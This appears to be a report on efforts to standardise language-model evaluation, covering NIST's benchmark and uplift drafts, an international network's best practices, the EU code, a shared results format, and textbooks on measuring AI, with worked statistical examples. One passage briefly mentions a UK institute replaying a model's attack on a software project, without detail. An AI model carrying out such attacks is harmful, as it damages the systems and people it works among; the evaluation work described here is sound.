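Language model evaluation is hard to standardise partly because developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which reviews earlier research. Researchers who probe a model without permission may lose their access or face legal threats. Auditors also lack shared standards and tools. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have struggled with funding, staffing and access to information, and that short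 deadlines raise doubts about the quality of their findings.

Few interviews with independent evaluators exist. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on half-hour conversations with eight people, five of them at outside evaluation organisations and one in government. It omits two more people because they had spoken off the record and their attributions could not be confirmed in time.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to that of employees. This could remove some of the obstacles, though the evaluators would still depend on the companies' goodwill. Interviews could establish whether the evaluators get the documents and time they ask for, but somebody else would have to check the evidence to judge whether their conclusions are right.

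## Standards documents: what has been agreed and what is left open

Developers, buyers and regulators need different tests, but they could agree on how to describe a test, run it carefully and report it. In 2026, US agencies and an international group of governments published guidance on this, most of it voluntary and much of it still in draft.

### NIST's draft for automated benchmarks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026. In the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asks readers which practices in the draft are already established. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test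 AI systems.

The draft has nine practices in three stages:

| Stage | Practices | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Define the objective; select benchmarks | Write down what the test should measure and how people will use the result |
| Running the test | Design the protocol; write the code; run it and track results; debug | Weigh comparability, realism and cost, and look for faults and cheating |
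| Results | Analyse statistically; share details and data; qualify claims | Give the uncertainty, and don't claim more than the benchmark supports |

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should record whether a benchmark measures the objective directly or is only a proxy for it. They should also think hard before giving a model internet access, since it may look up the answers. CAISI considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured tasks that don't change over time and whose answers a program can check, and less suitable for subjective tasks or work that people and models do together.

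The draft also covers agents, and advises treating the scaffold, the budget and the stopping conditions as settings of the test. The Box Commons, a small group that promotes safety standards for agents, praises this advice in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026).

This advice would probably have prevented the worst fault in RedSage-Bench. An evaluator who followed the debugging practice would have noticed Qwen3.6's empty replies and traced them to the line-break rule. But two teams could follow the draft by documenting their choice of scoring method, reporting the uncertainty and qualifying their claims, and still get scores 41 points apart for Gemma-4, if one compared answer probabilities and the other made the model write its answer. The draft would only make that gap easier to explain.

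NIST does not appear to have published a final version of its January draft. The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and international guidance from July still refers to the draft. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### What commenters wanted to add

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right. They mean how dependably an agent works, not the reliability of a measurement. They divide it into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, predictability (whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do).

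Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of attempts. The first always solves the same seven tasks out of ten and always fails the other three, while the second has a 70% chance on every task. Over five attempts at each task, the first succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks, but the second does so on only about 17% (0.7⁵). A company could give the first agent the seven tasks it can do and keep the other three for its staff, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the second.

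The Princeton group tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They also found that errors in τ-bench's answer key made agents look overconfident. When the key marked a correct answer wrong, a confident agent lost credit for both its answer and its confidence.

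They want NIST to require repeated runs, and they use five per task themselves. Repeated runs are necessary for measuring consistency, but if the total number of attempts is fixed, requiring five runs everywhere would make many accuracy estimates less precise. With 1,000 attempts, an evaluator could ask 1,000 questions once or 200 questions five times. Using the variances from the earlier GPQA-Diamond example, the standard error of generalized accuracy would be 1.1 points in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

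A coalition of 18 civil-rights and civil-society groups objected that an evaluator can follow good procedure and still test the wrong thing. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on the alliance's evaluation of models that recommend houses to buyers. The evaluation checked whether the models directed people to different areas according to race, a practice called steering that general benchmarks don't test for.

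The coalition wants evaluators to test for two kinds of discrimination in fields such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment means that a model responds differently to requests that differ only in a trait such as the buyer's race. Disparate impact means that outcomes are worse for one group even though the model applies the same rule to everyone. A model that never saw a buyer's race could pass a test for disparate treatment but fail one for disparate impact, for example because it relied on postcodes.

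The alliance's staff had to read the raw data to find invented content and faults in the prompt template, which automatic scoring had missed. They also identified the withdrawal of a judge model as a serious risk, and the coalition asks for a written plan for replacing one. Many of the coalition's requests use the word "require", which does not fit a voluntary document. NIST could recommend a test for discrimination, but a legislature or regulator would have to make it compulsory.

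NIST's draft practices are for organisations that test voluntarily. The Box Commons points out that insurers and certifiers who use the results also need a pass mark, an independent evaluator and a record of who handled the evidence. The group adds that the draft lacks guidance on how often to repeat a test and which changes to a model should trigger a new one.

### What ten governments and institutions agreed

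The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to NIST (2026), members met companies and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. In July 2026 the network published a longer document, *Best Practice*, which builds on NIST's draft and gives more specific advice to outside evaluators who use existing tests.

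Its main contribution is to partly resolve the conflict between comparing models under equal conditions and bringing out the best in each. The network separates generating answers from scoring them. Evaluators should always score every model's answers with the same criteria and graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose. To find out what a model is capable of, they may adapt the prompt to it.

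Scoring every model by the same rule can still disadvantage some of them. Exact match on RedSage-Bench applied one rule to all ten models but penalised the four that often added text after the answer letter. To avoid this, an evaluator would have to adapt the prompt until those models wrote only the letter, or choose a scoring rule that accepts answers with or without the extra text.

Adapting the prompt creates a further risk, because an evaluator who tries many prompts on the same questions may pick one that suits those questions by luck. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three sets:

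- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand.
- A tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20 to 30%, which the evaluator uses only for the final score.

This protection makes scores on a small benchmark much less precise. Only about 40 to 59 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions would be left for the final score. If a model answered 85% of them correctly, the standard error would be between 4.6 and 5.6 points, compared with 2.5 for the full set. A score that imprecise can't separate most leading models. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning items matters more, so an evaluator with a large benchmark can set aside a smaller share for tuning.

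The network also wants evaluators to keep complete logs, number each version of a test, run a small trial first and record the provider that served the model. They should compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, which can reveal a badly configured model. But an evaluator who looks for faults only when the scores disagree will miss any fault that makes them agree, so the outside result will tend to confirm the developer's.

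### What the international document leaves out

The network limits its advice to automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes several other kinds of evaluation and, for some of them, refers readers to other guidance:

| Excluded | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Agent tests | The scaffold, tools and computing environment affect the score |
| Adversarial tests of safeguards | They show whether a user can get past a model's protections |
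| Tests of behavioural tendencies | They ask what a model is likely to do, as opposed to what it can do |
| Expert assessment of professional work | Many tasks have no answer that a program can check |
| Studies of how much AI helps people | The effect depends on the user as well as the model |
| Open-world evaluations | A single long project is hard to repeat |
| Building new tests | Existing benchmarks may not cover the evaluator's question |
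| Interpreting results | A score does not determine what anyone should conclude from it |

Most of the questions that governments ask about dangerous models fall into these categories. A regulator who wants to know whether a model would attack a computer system needs an agent test and a test of the model's tendencies. The UK institute's replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project were both kinds of test. The network says that many of its practices also apply to agents and that it may cover the excluded areas later.

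Interpretation is the document's largest omission, because it is the most demanding of the four meanings of "standardise". The document does ask evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to explain why their tasks represent it. This limits what they can later claim, but it doesn't settle what to conclude from a score.

Even the vocabulary isn't settled. The network calls a set of test items an "evaluation", while many people call it a "benchmark". It also uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST's draft calls "performance optimisation".

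### A test with unseen data

NIST also began running tests itself. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme started in July 2026 and opened for evaluation in August. As NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* explains, organisations volunteer their models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment on data the developers have not seen. It scores every model with the same measures and publishes the results. Other organisations can supply data and get results on their own task without running the evaluation themselves.

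This resembles the common task method of the 1980s, with NIST again as the referee. But competitors then shared a training set, whereas developers now choose their own data and can still prepare for the kind of task being tested.

According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks test how well models that handle both text and images can analyse pictures from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme fixes the items and the scoring for these few narrow uses, and NIST plans to add more tasks in four phases. For now, NIST warns that results on these tasks may not carry over to others, and that a good result is not an endorsement.

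### Measuring how much AI helps people

In November 2026, NIST took up one of the areas the network had left out. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) announced a draft numbered SP 2400-801, with comments due by 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) reports in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that an executive order by President Trump introduced this name for AI. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with an AI system over what they could do without one, for instance with an internet search.

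The usual way to measure it is a randomised trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, discuss the difficulties of such trials and possible solutions. In the simplest design, the evaluator assigns people at random to work with or without the model, and estimates

uplift = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it. The standard error, with n people in each group, is

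√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / n)

Suppose 40% of 50 people succeed with the model and 30% of another 50 succeed without it. The uplift is 10 points with a standard error of 9.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −9 to 29 points. The model might help a lot or hinder slightly. With 200 people in each group, the interval would narrow to between about 1 and 19 points, but if the task needs specialists, the evaluator may not find that many.

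A common method for uplift trials would have to specify which tools the comparison group may use. If the group can use a search engine that gives AI-generated answers, the trial measures the model's advantage over another AI system. If it can't, the trial compares the model with a way of working that people may no longer use. Two trials of the same model could therefore report different uplift without either being wrong.

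### The EU code and the wider standards bodies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to having legal force. The network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects the model's behaviour in the test rather than a fault in the procedure. Qwen3.6's zero on RedSage-Bench, for example, lacked internal validity. External validity means that the result also holds under real conditions, and reproducibility means that someone else can get the same result.

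Signing the code is voluntary. Until a formal European standard exists, providers that must evaluate their models under Article 55 of the AI Act can rely on an approved code to show that they comply, while those that don't sign must show compliance in another way. The code makes the Act's phrase about standardised protocols somewhat more specific by naming properties that an evaluation should have, but providers can try to achieve them with different tests.

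Regulators have to decide how much evidence is enough. Repeated runs differ by chance, so reproducibility can't mean getting the same number each time. External validity is even harder to show for attacks that have never happened. Batzner and colleagues add that current reporting lacks even the basic uniformity that reproducible risk assessment needs.

A formal international standard would normally come from ISO and IEC, whose joint subcommittee, SC 42, works on AI. In 2025, NIST set out a plan to write a "zero draft", or first text, of a high-level standard for testing AI and give it to the committee that represents the United States. If that committee proposed the draft and SC 42 accepted it, the members would develop it by consensus, and NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor. In July 2026, NIST used the same approach for documentation with *Guidance and Templates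 for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a zero draft of templates that developers could use to describe their systems to the public.

Industry groups have standardised some narrower things. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs MLPerf, which times how fast computers train and run models. Batzner and colleagues count it among the shared protocols that have made results easier to compare. Speed is much easier to standardise than reasoning because time has an agreed unit. MLCommons also has a safety benchmark, AILuminate, which grades chatbots' replies to hazardous requests. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has written a standard for the conditions under which third parties work, such as their access to a model and their independence from its developer. It addresses some of the obstacles for independent evaluators but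 does not specify how to score a test.

### A shared format for results

Batzner and colleagues developed Every Eval Ever, a format that standardises only how evaluations are recorded. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 more commented informally. The format included a field only if somebody already reported it, most contributors considered it necessary for understanding or reusing a score, and others could be expected to report it in future.

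Each record covers one run and has five blocks. The last column below shows how a record might look for LLaMA 65B's score of 48.8% on MMLU, which Hugging Face obtained with the EleutherAI harness in 2023.

| Block | Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | `source_type` | Whether the score comes from a publication or leaderboard, or directly from a run | `documentation` |
| Source | `evaluator_relationship` | Whether the developer, an outside party or the record's contributor ran the test | `third_party` |
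| Model | Identifier | Developer and model name | `meta/llama-65b` |
| Model | `inference_platform` or `inference_engine` | The hosted service or local program that ran the model | Unknown |
| Configuration | `generation_config` | Settings such as temperature, number of samples and stopping rules | Unknown |
| Results | Score | The result on one measure | 48.8 |
| Results | `metric_config` | The type of measure, its range, and whether lower is better | Continuous, 0 to 100, higher is better |
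| Results | Uncertainty | A standard error or confidence interval | Not reported |
| Single items | Companion file | Prompts, replies and marks for each item | None |

A second record would hold the same model's score of 63.7% under HELM. The database keeps both records and shows that the software differed, so readers don't have to learn this from a blog post. Each run has its own identifier because two runs with the same recorded settings may still differ in something unrecorded.

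The `metric_config` field prevents readers from misinterpreting a score. A score of 0.31 is poor for the share of programming problems solved, but may be good for toxicity, where lower is better. The companion file can hold a single reply, a whole conversation or an agent's complete sequence of tool calls, so researchers can apply a new marking rule to old answers.

Converters turn results from HELM, the EleutherAI harness and Inspect AI into records, so contributors who use these tools don't have to fill them in by hand. Software then checks that each record has the required fields and values of the right type. It can check that a temperature is a number but not that the evaluator used that temperature. Contributors cannot alter a record once the project has accepted it, and have to publish a correction or retraction instead.

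### What each document fixes

The table compares the documents by the four meanings of standardisation: the same items, the same procedure, the same form of reporting, and agreement on what follows from a score.

| Document | Items | Procedure | Reporting | Conclusions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Evaluator chooses | General practices | Recommends details and uncertainty | Asks for qualified claims | Voluntary |
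| International network | Evaluator chooses | Same scoring, flexible prompts | Recommends logs and settings | Excluded | Voluntary |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Same unseen data | Same measures and scoring | NIST publishes results | Warns against generalising | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 300-1 (draft) | – | – | Templates | – | Voluntary |
| EU code, Appendix 3 | Provider chooses | Must be valid | Must be reproducible | Must hold outside the test | Binding only through the AI Act |
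| Every Eval Ever | Any | Any | Same format | – | None |

Most of what has been agreed concerns general procedures and reporting. Only NIST's testing programme sets the test items, and it covers three narrow tasks. NIST's statistical report, AI 800-3, helps evaluators state what a score estimates but does not prescribe a test.

Contracts can turn voluntary guidance into a practical requirement. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government buys AI for its USAi platform. If buyers began to require evaluations that follow AI 800-2, suppliers that refused would lose the sale.

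### Fix the rules now, or wait?

People who want rules set soon point out that important decisions already depend on evaluations. The civil-rights coalition writes that housing authorities, courts and benefits agencies already use AI models, often without adequate testing, and that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework. The Box Commons reports that insurers already use evaluation data to set premiums for companies that operate AI systems. If standards bodies wait for the science to mature, these users will keep relying on scores without knowing the settings used to produce them.

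Many of the faults described in earlier sections can also be corrected without further research. Nobody defends counting a provider's error messages as a model's answers, or publishing a score without saying which scaffold produced it. A rule against these practices would be useful even if researchers never agreed on what reasoning is.

The case for waiting is strongest for rules that specify which test to use. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for only five months, and the public comment period for AI 800-2 alone took two months. A standard that named SWE-Bench Pro in spring would have required a test that OpenAI, its best-known supporter, had stopped recommending by summer.

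Fixed procedures also become outdated. If a standard had made RedSage-Bench's original settings compulsory, evaluators would have had to record a zero for Qwen3.6 or break the rules. Legal force would also give developers a stronger reason to train their models for the test. The coalition similarly warns that evaluation frameworks often become targets for developers.

Some variety in evaluation may remain however mature the science becomes. In August 2026, NIST published a draft called AI 200-2, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that AI is used in many fields, with different requirements and methods. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from ANSI, the body that coordinates US standards, contrasts the method with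 "one-size-fits-all tests". Two hospitals using the method might design assessments that suit their own needs but can't be compared with each other.

A mistake does more harm in some of these kinds of rule than in others. If a standard requires evaluators to report a setting that turns out not to matter, they waste a little time. A standard that fixes the wrong prompt or token limit can make a good model look useless, and a law that sets a pass mark on a flawed test can keep a safe product off the market or let a dangerous one on. This is a reason to standardise reporting first and to give any compulsory test an expiry date, although reporting rules alone would not make scores comparable.

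Both sides assume that standards change what evaluators do, an assumption that researchers could test. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) considers how to judge whether work on AI standards succeeds. For AI 800-2, researchers could give twenty teams the same model and the same question, have half of them follow the draft, and compare the spread of scores in each group.

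## Textbooks and guides: what the field teaches

Standards documents mostly leave the choice of test to evaluators, who have to learn how to choose from other sources. Six of the main texts that teach this appeared in 2025 or 2026. They differ on whether an evaluation should produce an estimate of ability, a ranking, or a list of faults to fix.

### Who each text is for

*AI Measurement Science*, by Truong and Koyejo, is an online textbook for researchers, practitioners and students who know some statistics, linear algebra and machine learning. It treats evaluation as inference, using a system's answers to estimate properties that nobody can observe directly. The 2025 edition starts from the response matrix, a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. These tables often have gaps. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the table of 72 models and 1,055 problems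 is only 88.8% full because older models took earlier, shorter versions of the test. Simple averages would therefore compare models on different problems.

Later chapters cover validity, reliability, choosing informative items, developers' incentives and red teaming. Truong and Koyejo say the book largely leaves out engineering at scale, law, tests that use images or sound, and the details of any one field, such as medicine.

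*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026) asks why benchmarks helped machine learning advance even though researchers broke the statistical rules for using them. Princeton University Press published the 376-page book on 6 October 2026, and the Max Planck Institute lists an online version from 2025. The book begins with the mathematics of prediction and the holdout method, then compares machine learning with sciences whose results often fail to replicate. Hardt argues that machine learning avoided a similar crisis thanks more to the community's norms and habits than to its statistics. The last chapters cover language models, combined rankings and LLM judges. The book has no chapter on construct validity or agents.

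Hugging Face's evaluation guidebook, by its Open Evals team, is for people who train or choose models, and it gives more practical detail than the two academic books. Early in training, for example, models can't yet handle lettered options, so the guide recommends comparing the probabilities of the answer texts without showing the options. For finished chatbots, it recommends judging what the model writes.

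The guide also recommends removing a model's reasoning before looking for the answer, which was one of the three changes that raised Qwen3.6's score on RedSage-Bench from zero. It warns that some coding models produce a line break and a tab as a single token, so a rule that stops the model at a line-break token never takes effect. It also advises varying the limit on reply length by language. Many models split languages such as Burmese into far more tokens than English, so a limit that is generous in English may cut off a Burmese answer.

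*Evals for AI Engineers* (Shankar and Husain, 2026) sets out a process for testing and improving one product, so readers who want to rank general-purpose models would need another book. O'Reilly published it in October 2026 for software engineers, technical product managers and team leaders. Shankar and Husain are AI engineers who have worked on more than 35 AI products, and Shreya Shankar also worked on the study that described criteria drift. In an early table of contents, error analysis is the third of ten chapters, and automated graders come only in the fifth.

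Huyen's *AI Engineering* (2025), a book on building applications with large models, has two chapters on evaluation. The first, *Evaluation Methodology*, explains methods for judging open-ended output and their limits. The second covers choosing a model and building an evaluation pipeline. Huyen advises readers to work out where their system is likely to fail and design the evaluation around those places, even if this means redesigning the system.

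The UK AI Security Institute released its Engineering Playbook on 18 June 2026 for anyone who has to build the machinery of evaluation, from one researcher to a whole organisation. AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides that machinery into five layers:

- Evaluate: the software that runs and scores tests.
- Isolate: containment that matches the risk of the work.
- Connect: a gateway to model providers that records calls and controls costs.
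- Run: the researcher's machine, data and computing power.
- Scale: supercomputers for the largest open models.

The first layer is built on Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation harness, which has a library of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Four of the five layers concern the computers and services around a test, so a team could follow the playbook closely and still measure the wrong thing.

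| Text | Main readers | Central idea | What readers need to find elsewhere | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and Koyejo | Researchers and students | Estimate hidden abilities | Engineering, law, images and sound | Online, updated 30 June 2026 |
| Hardt | Machine learning researchers | Rankings last longer than scores | Agents, product tests | Printed October 2026 |
| Open Evals | Model builders and users | Know how text becomes a score | Benchmarks newer than 2025 | Online |
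| Shankar and Husain | Product teams | Find failures, then write checks | Comparing general-purpose models | Published October 2026 |
| Huyen | Application developers | Design tests around likely failures | A full treatment of evaluation | Published 2025 |
| AI Security Institute | Evaluation organisations | Build a platform in layers | What to measure | Online, released June 2026 |

### Did the chatbot improve?

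Suppose the parcel company in the earlier examples has updated its chatbot and wants to know whether the new version is better. It gives both versions the same 200 customer emails. Staff accept 160 of the old version's replies (80%) and 172 of the new version's (86%).

A reader of Truong and Koyejo would use these replies to estimate each version's ability to handle customer emails. Their 2025 edition ends with a checklist, which starts with a written definition of what the test should and should not measure. The reader would then plan how many emails to take from each subject, such as refunds or late parcels, and run a varied set of models on them to find out how hard each email is. The reader would need to revise or remove emails that don't fit the statistical model, perhaps because stronger models do worse on them.

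For simplicity, assume that all 200 emails are equally hard. In the Rasch model, each version's ability is then the log-odds of its success rate, which is 1.39 for the old version and 1.82 for the new one. The standard error is

SE = 1/√(Σ P(1 − P))

where P is the chance of passing each email. This gives 0.18 for the old version and 0.20 for the new one. According to the checklist, models whose scores overlap within two standard errors may not be meaningfully different. The two ranges here are 1.03 to 1.74 and 1.41 to 2.22, so the reader couldn't yet say that the chatbot had improved.

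This rule is stricter than an ordinary significance test. For two ranges of equal width to separate, the estimates must be four standard errors apart. The standard error of their difference is √2 times that of each estimate, so the rule requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, while the usual test requires two.

The same calculation shows when the emails have become too easy. *Reliability*, a chapter of the 2026 edition, gives the reliability of a test at a particular level of ability as

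ρ(θ) = 1 − 1/(I(θ)σ²)

where I(θ) is the sum of P(1 − P) over the items, and σ² is the variance in ability among the models. If σ² is 1, the 200 emails have a reliability of 0.97 for a version that passes 80% of them, but only 0.74 for one that passes 98%. The company would need harder emails to measure further progress.

A calculation called a decision study helps the company divide its budget between emails and graders. Suppose the difference between the versions has a standard error of 2.8 points from the choice of 200 emails and 2 points from the choice of one LLM judge. The combined error is √(2.8² + 2²), or 3.4 points. Four times as many emails would reduce this to 2.4 points, but no number of emails could bring it below 2, because the judge's error would remain. At that point the company should pay for a second judge.

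Product teams can use the methods in Hardt's book, although it is not a manual for them. A team following it would test both versions on emails that nobody had used while preparing the update, and compare the results email by email. Suppose the new version alone passes 22 emails, the old version alone passes 10, and both pass or both fail the rest. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 5% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the new version ranks higher. The checklist's rule found no clear difference in the same data, because it requires stronger evidence and doesn't remove the variation that the two versions share, as comparing them email by email does.

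The book teaches that the sample needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. The company would need about 800 emails to confirm a lead of 3 points as firmly as this lead of 6.

A reader of Shankar and Husain would start with the replies. Shankar and Husain teach teams to uncover, categorise and prioritise failures before they automate anything. Somebody at the company reads the failed replies, writes a short note on what went wrong in each, groups similar notes and counts the groups:

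| What went wrong | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| States the delivery policy wrongly | 18 | 5 |
| Doesn't answer the question | 14 | 9 |
| Promises delivery on a particular day | 2 | 11 |
| Other | 6 | 3 |
| All failures | 40 | 28 |

The update fixed most of the policy mistakes but made the chatbot promise delivery dates, which the company can't guarantee. A few lines of code can catch most of these promises. Deciding whether a reply answers the question probably takes an LLM judge, which the team should check against its own grading. The team can then run both checks on every later version. The company might hold back the update until the promises stop, even though the new version has a higher estimated ability and rank.

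All three methods use stored emails, so their results may not match how customers react. *AI Model Evaluation* (Manning) also teaches shadow traffic, in which a new version receives copies of live requests but customers don't see its replies. The company could do this for a week and then run an A/B test. *Practical LLM Evaluation for Production Systems* (2026) covers regression gates, tests that a new version must pass before release. A gate based only on the total would have let this update through, so the company would also need one for date promises.

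### What error analysis can miss

Error analysis depends on which replies somebody reads. A random sample of 100 replies has a 95% chance of containing a fault that affects 3% of replies, but only a 39% chance of containing one that affects 0.5%. The team also needs red teaming to find rare and serious faults.

Counting failures by type can also lead to the mistake in Freedman's paradox. If each of the 13 date promises were equally likely to come from either version, a split as uneven as 11 to 2 would happen about 2% of the time. But the team noticed this group only after reading the replies, and with enough groups, one will often show a striking difference by chance. The team should write the check first and then count the promises in new emails.

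The counts also depend on the reader's judgement. Another member of staff might classify a promised date as a tone problem, or not notice it. Having two people label the same replies would show how large this effect is.

Evaluators outside product teams have adopted a similar practice. In an October 2025 post listed under *Science of Evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute explained why it analyses transcripts of agents' runs. An agent may score zero on a task because the model lacks the skill or because the scaffold rejected its commands, and a transcript can show which.

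### Where the texts disagree

Hardt considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they stayed consistent across image datasets when accuracy figures did not. Truong and Koyejo want estimates on a defined scale, reported with their errors. They warn in their *Conclusion* that a ranking can look stable simply because averaging over many items cancels out a lot of noise, and that prompts and graders often affect scores more than differences between models do.

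Each approach suits some decisions. If December's emails are harder, both versions of the chatbot may pass fewer of them while the new one stays ahead. The ranking is then enough to choose a version. But if staff have to answer every email the chatbot gets wrong, a company that receives 1,000 emails a day needs to know whether that will be 140 emails or 280. It can't get that number from the ranking, and it can get it from last month's score only if the emails stay similar.

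A ranking of models can also fail to hold for a new use. Garrett Alarcon, a Stanford student, wrote 3,827 questions from US military publications and tested 11 models on them. The models' ranking on these questions had a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking on each of two general benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The result gives an organisation a reason to run its own test, but it doesn't prove that general rankings are useless to it.

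The guides also differ on how far to trust general benchmarks. For common subjects such as mathematics and code, Open Evals suggests trying the models at the top of the leaderboards first, since lower-ranked ones are unlikely to work if those fail. For less common needs, it recommends custom tests. In their email course *Ship AI Products with Confidence*, Husain and Shankar call generic measures such as "helpfulness" too vague and say that model benchmarks don't reflect the failures of a particular application. Aryan (2025) writes in *LLMOps* that many metrics and scoreboards are useful only briefly or for a narrow set of purposes.

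This disagreement is small, because the advice applies to different decisions. AI Engineer's *Evals and Benchmarks*, a guide for practitioners, separates benchmarks, which give everyone the same tasks for comparison, from application evals, which test the work one product must do. The parcel company could reasonably use a leaderboard to pick three candidate models and its own emails to choose between them. It shouldn't use a leaderboard to decide whether an update had improved its prompt, because the leaderboard contains neither the prompt nor the emails.

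The choice between psychometric models and error analysis is harder, because both take time that a small team may not have. Psychometric models need answers from many systems. The company has two versions of one chatbot, so it would have to run other models on its emails to estimate how hard each email is. It could then test with fewer emails. Truong and Koyejo report that 50 questions chosen to suit each model can support the same decisions as thousands. Another Stanford student, Dinesh Katupputhur Ramprasath, recovered nearly the full ranking on MMLU from about 5% of its items, but could not shorten BBQ, a test of social bias, in the same way.

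For a company with one product and a few hundred emails, error analysis is probably the better place to start, because it shows what to fix. An organisation that compares dozens of models every month gains more from the statistics. The statistics can also help people choose which test items to read. Truong and Koyejo describe a method that flags items with odd patterns of answers, and up to 84% of the items it flagged had real faults, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. Someone still has to read the flagged items to identify the faulty ones.

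None of the texts on what to measure treats one headline number as enough. Truong and Koyejo describe a score as evidence about ability, not ability itself. Open Evals tells model builders that they can claim only to be best on particular samples, which they hope represent the wider skill. Hardt expects accuracy figures to change with the dataset. Huyen begins with ways the system can fail, as do Shankar and Husain. The academic and practical books also agree that an LLM judge needs to be checked against human judgments.

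### Agents are still the hardest subject to teach

Truong and Koyejo include agents in the response matrix by giving each combination of model and scaffold its own row. But they developed their statistical models for systems that give one reply to one prompt, and they list agents among the open problems. In a test where an agent takes 60 steps to fix a bug, the item could be the whole task or each step. Treating each step as an item violates the usual formulas' assumption that items don't depend on one another, because a mistake at step 5 changes every step that follows.

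On the page for Stanford University's *CS 321M* (2026), the course that goes with the textbook, student Vasundhara Srinivasan reports that differences between agents explain less than 3% of the variance in three agent benchmarks, while the fit between particular agents and particular tasks explains 7 to 23%. Srinivasan concludes that leaderboards rank agents by specialisation rather than capability.

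That conclusion is too strong for the overall ranking, because a leaderboard averages over many tasks. If the agents' share were 2% and the share due to fit 20%, averaging over 100 tasks would shrink the share due to fit to 0.2%, well below the agents' 2%. The figures are more worrying for a buyer who cares about one kind of task, because the effect of fit doesn't average out there.

Gilbert Gao, another student, found that adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't always make it more reliable. In data from six models that use software tools, reliability levelled off at about 0.55 as the number of tasks grew, because the models differed in which skills they had. More tasks that call for the same skills can't correct for this. Gao recommends using several judges and either sampling more skills or reporting each skill separately. The 0.55 figure is uncertain because it comes from only six models.

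The practical texts treat agents mainly as an engineering problem. The UK institute's playbook covers running untrusted code safely, and the early contents of Shankar and Husain's book include a chapter on multi-turn conversations. *Practical LLM Evaluation for Production Systems* promises to show how to check an agent's tool calls and its behaviour over long tasks.

### Courses and training

CS 321M ran at Stanford in spring 2026 for graduate students who already knew machine learning, probability, linear algebra and Python. In one assignment, worth 15% of the grade, students judged six real claims about benchmarks against five kinds of validity, predicted what their classmates would decide, and then defended their views in a structured debate. In another, a competition worth 25%, each team built a program to predict how models would do on questions they had not yet been tested on.

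An earlier Stanford University description of the course lists two homeworks, three quizzes and a project instead, so the teaching is changing along with the textbook. In the same term, Tijana Zrnic taught a Stanford course on making AI systems reliable and scientifically sound. Its schedule (Zrnic, 2026) opens with benchmarks, the holdout method and adaptive overfitting, which Hardt's early chapters also cover.

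Practitioners have shorter options. Husain and Shankar's free email course has 17 parts and draws on material they have taught to over 2,000 engineers and product managers. O'Reilly hosts a live AI Evaluations Bootcamp, which ran over two days in January 2026 and again in March. Its teacher, Panos, is also writing a book, and asks engineers, auditors and product managers to review draft chapters in *Writing the 'Evaluating AI Systems' Book*.

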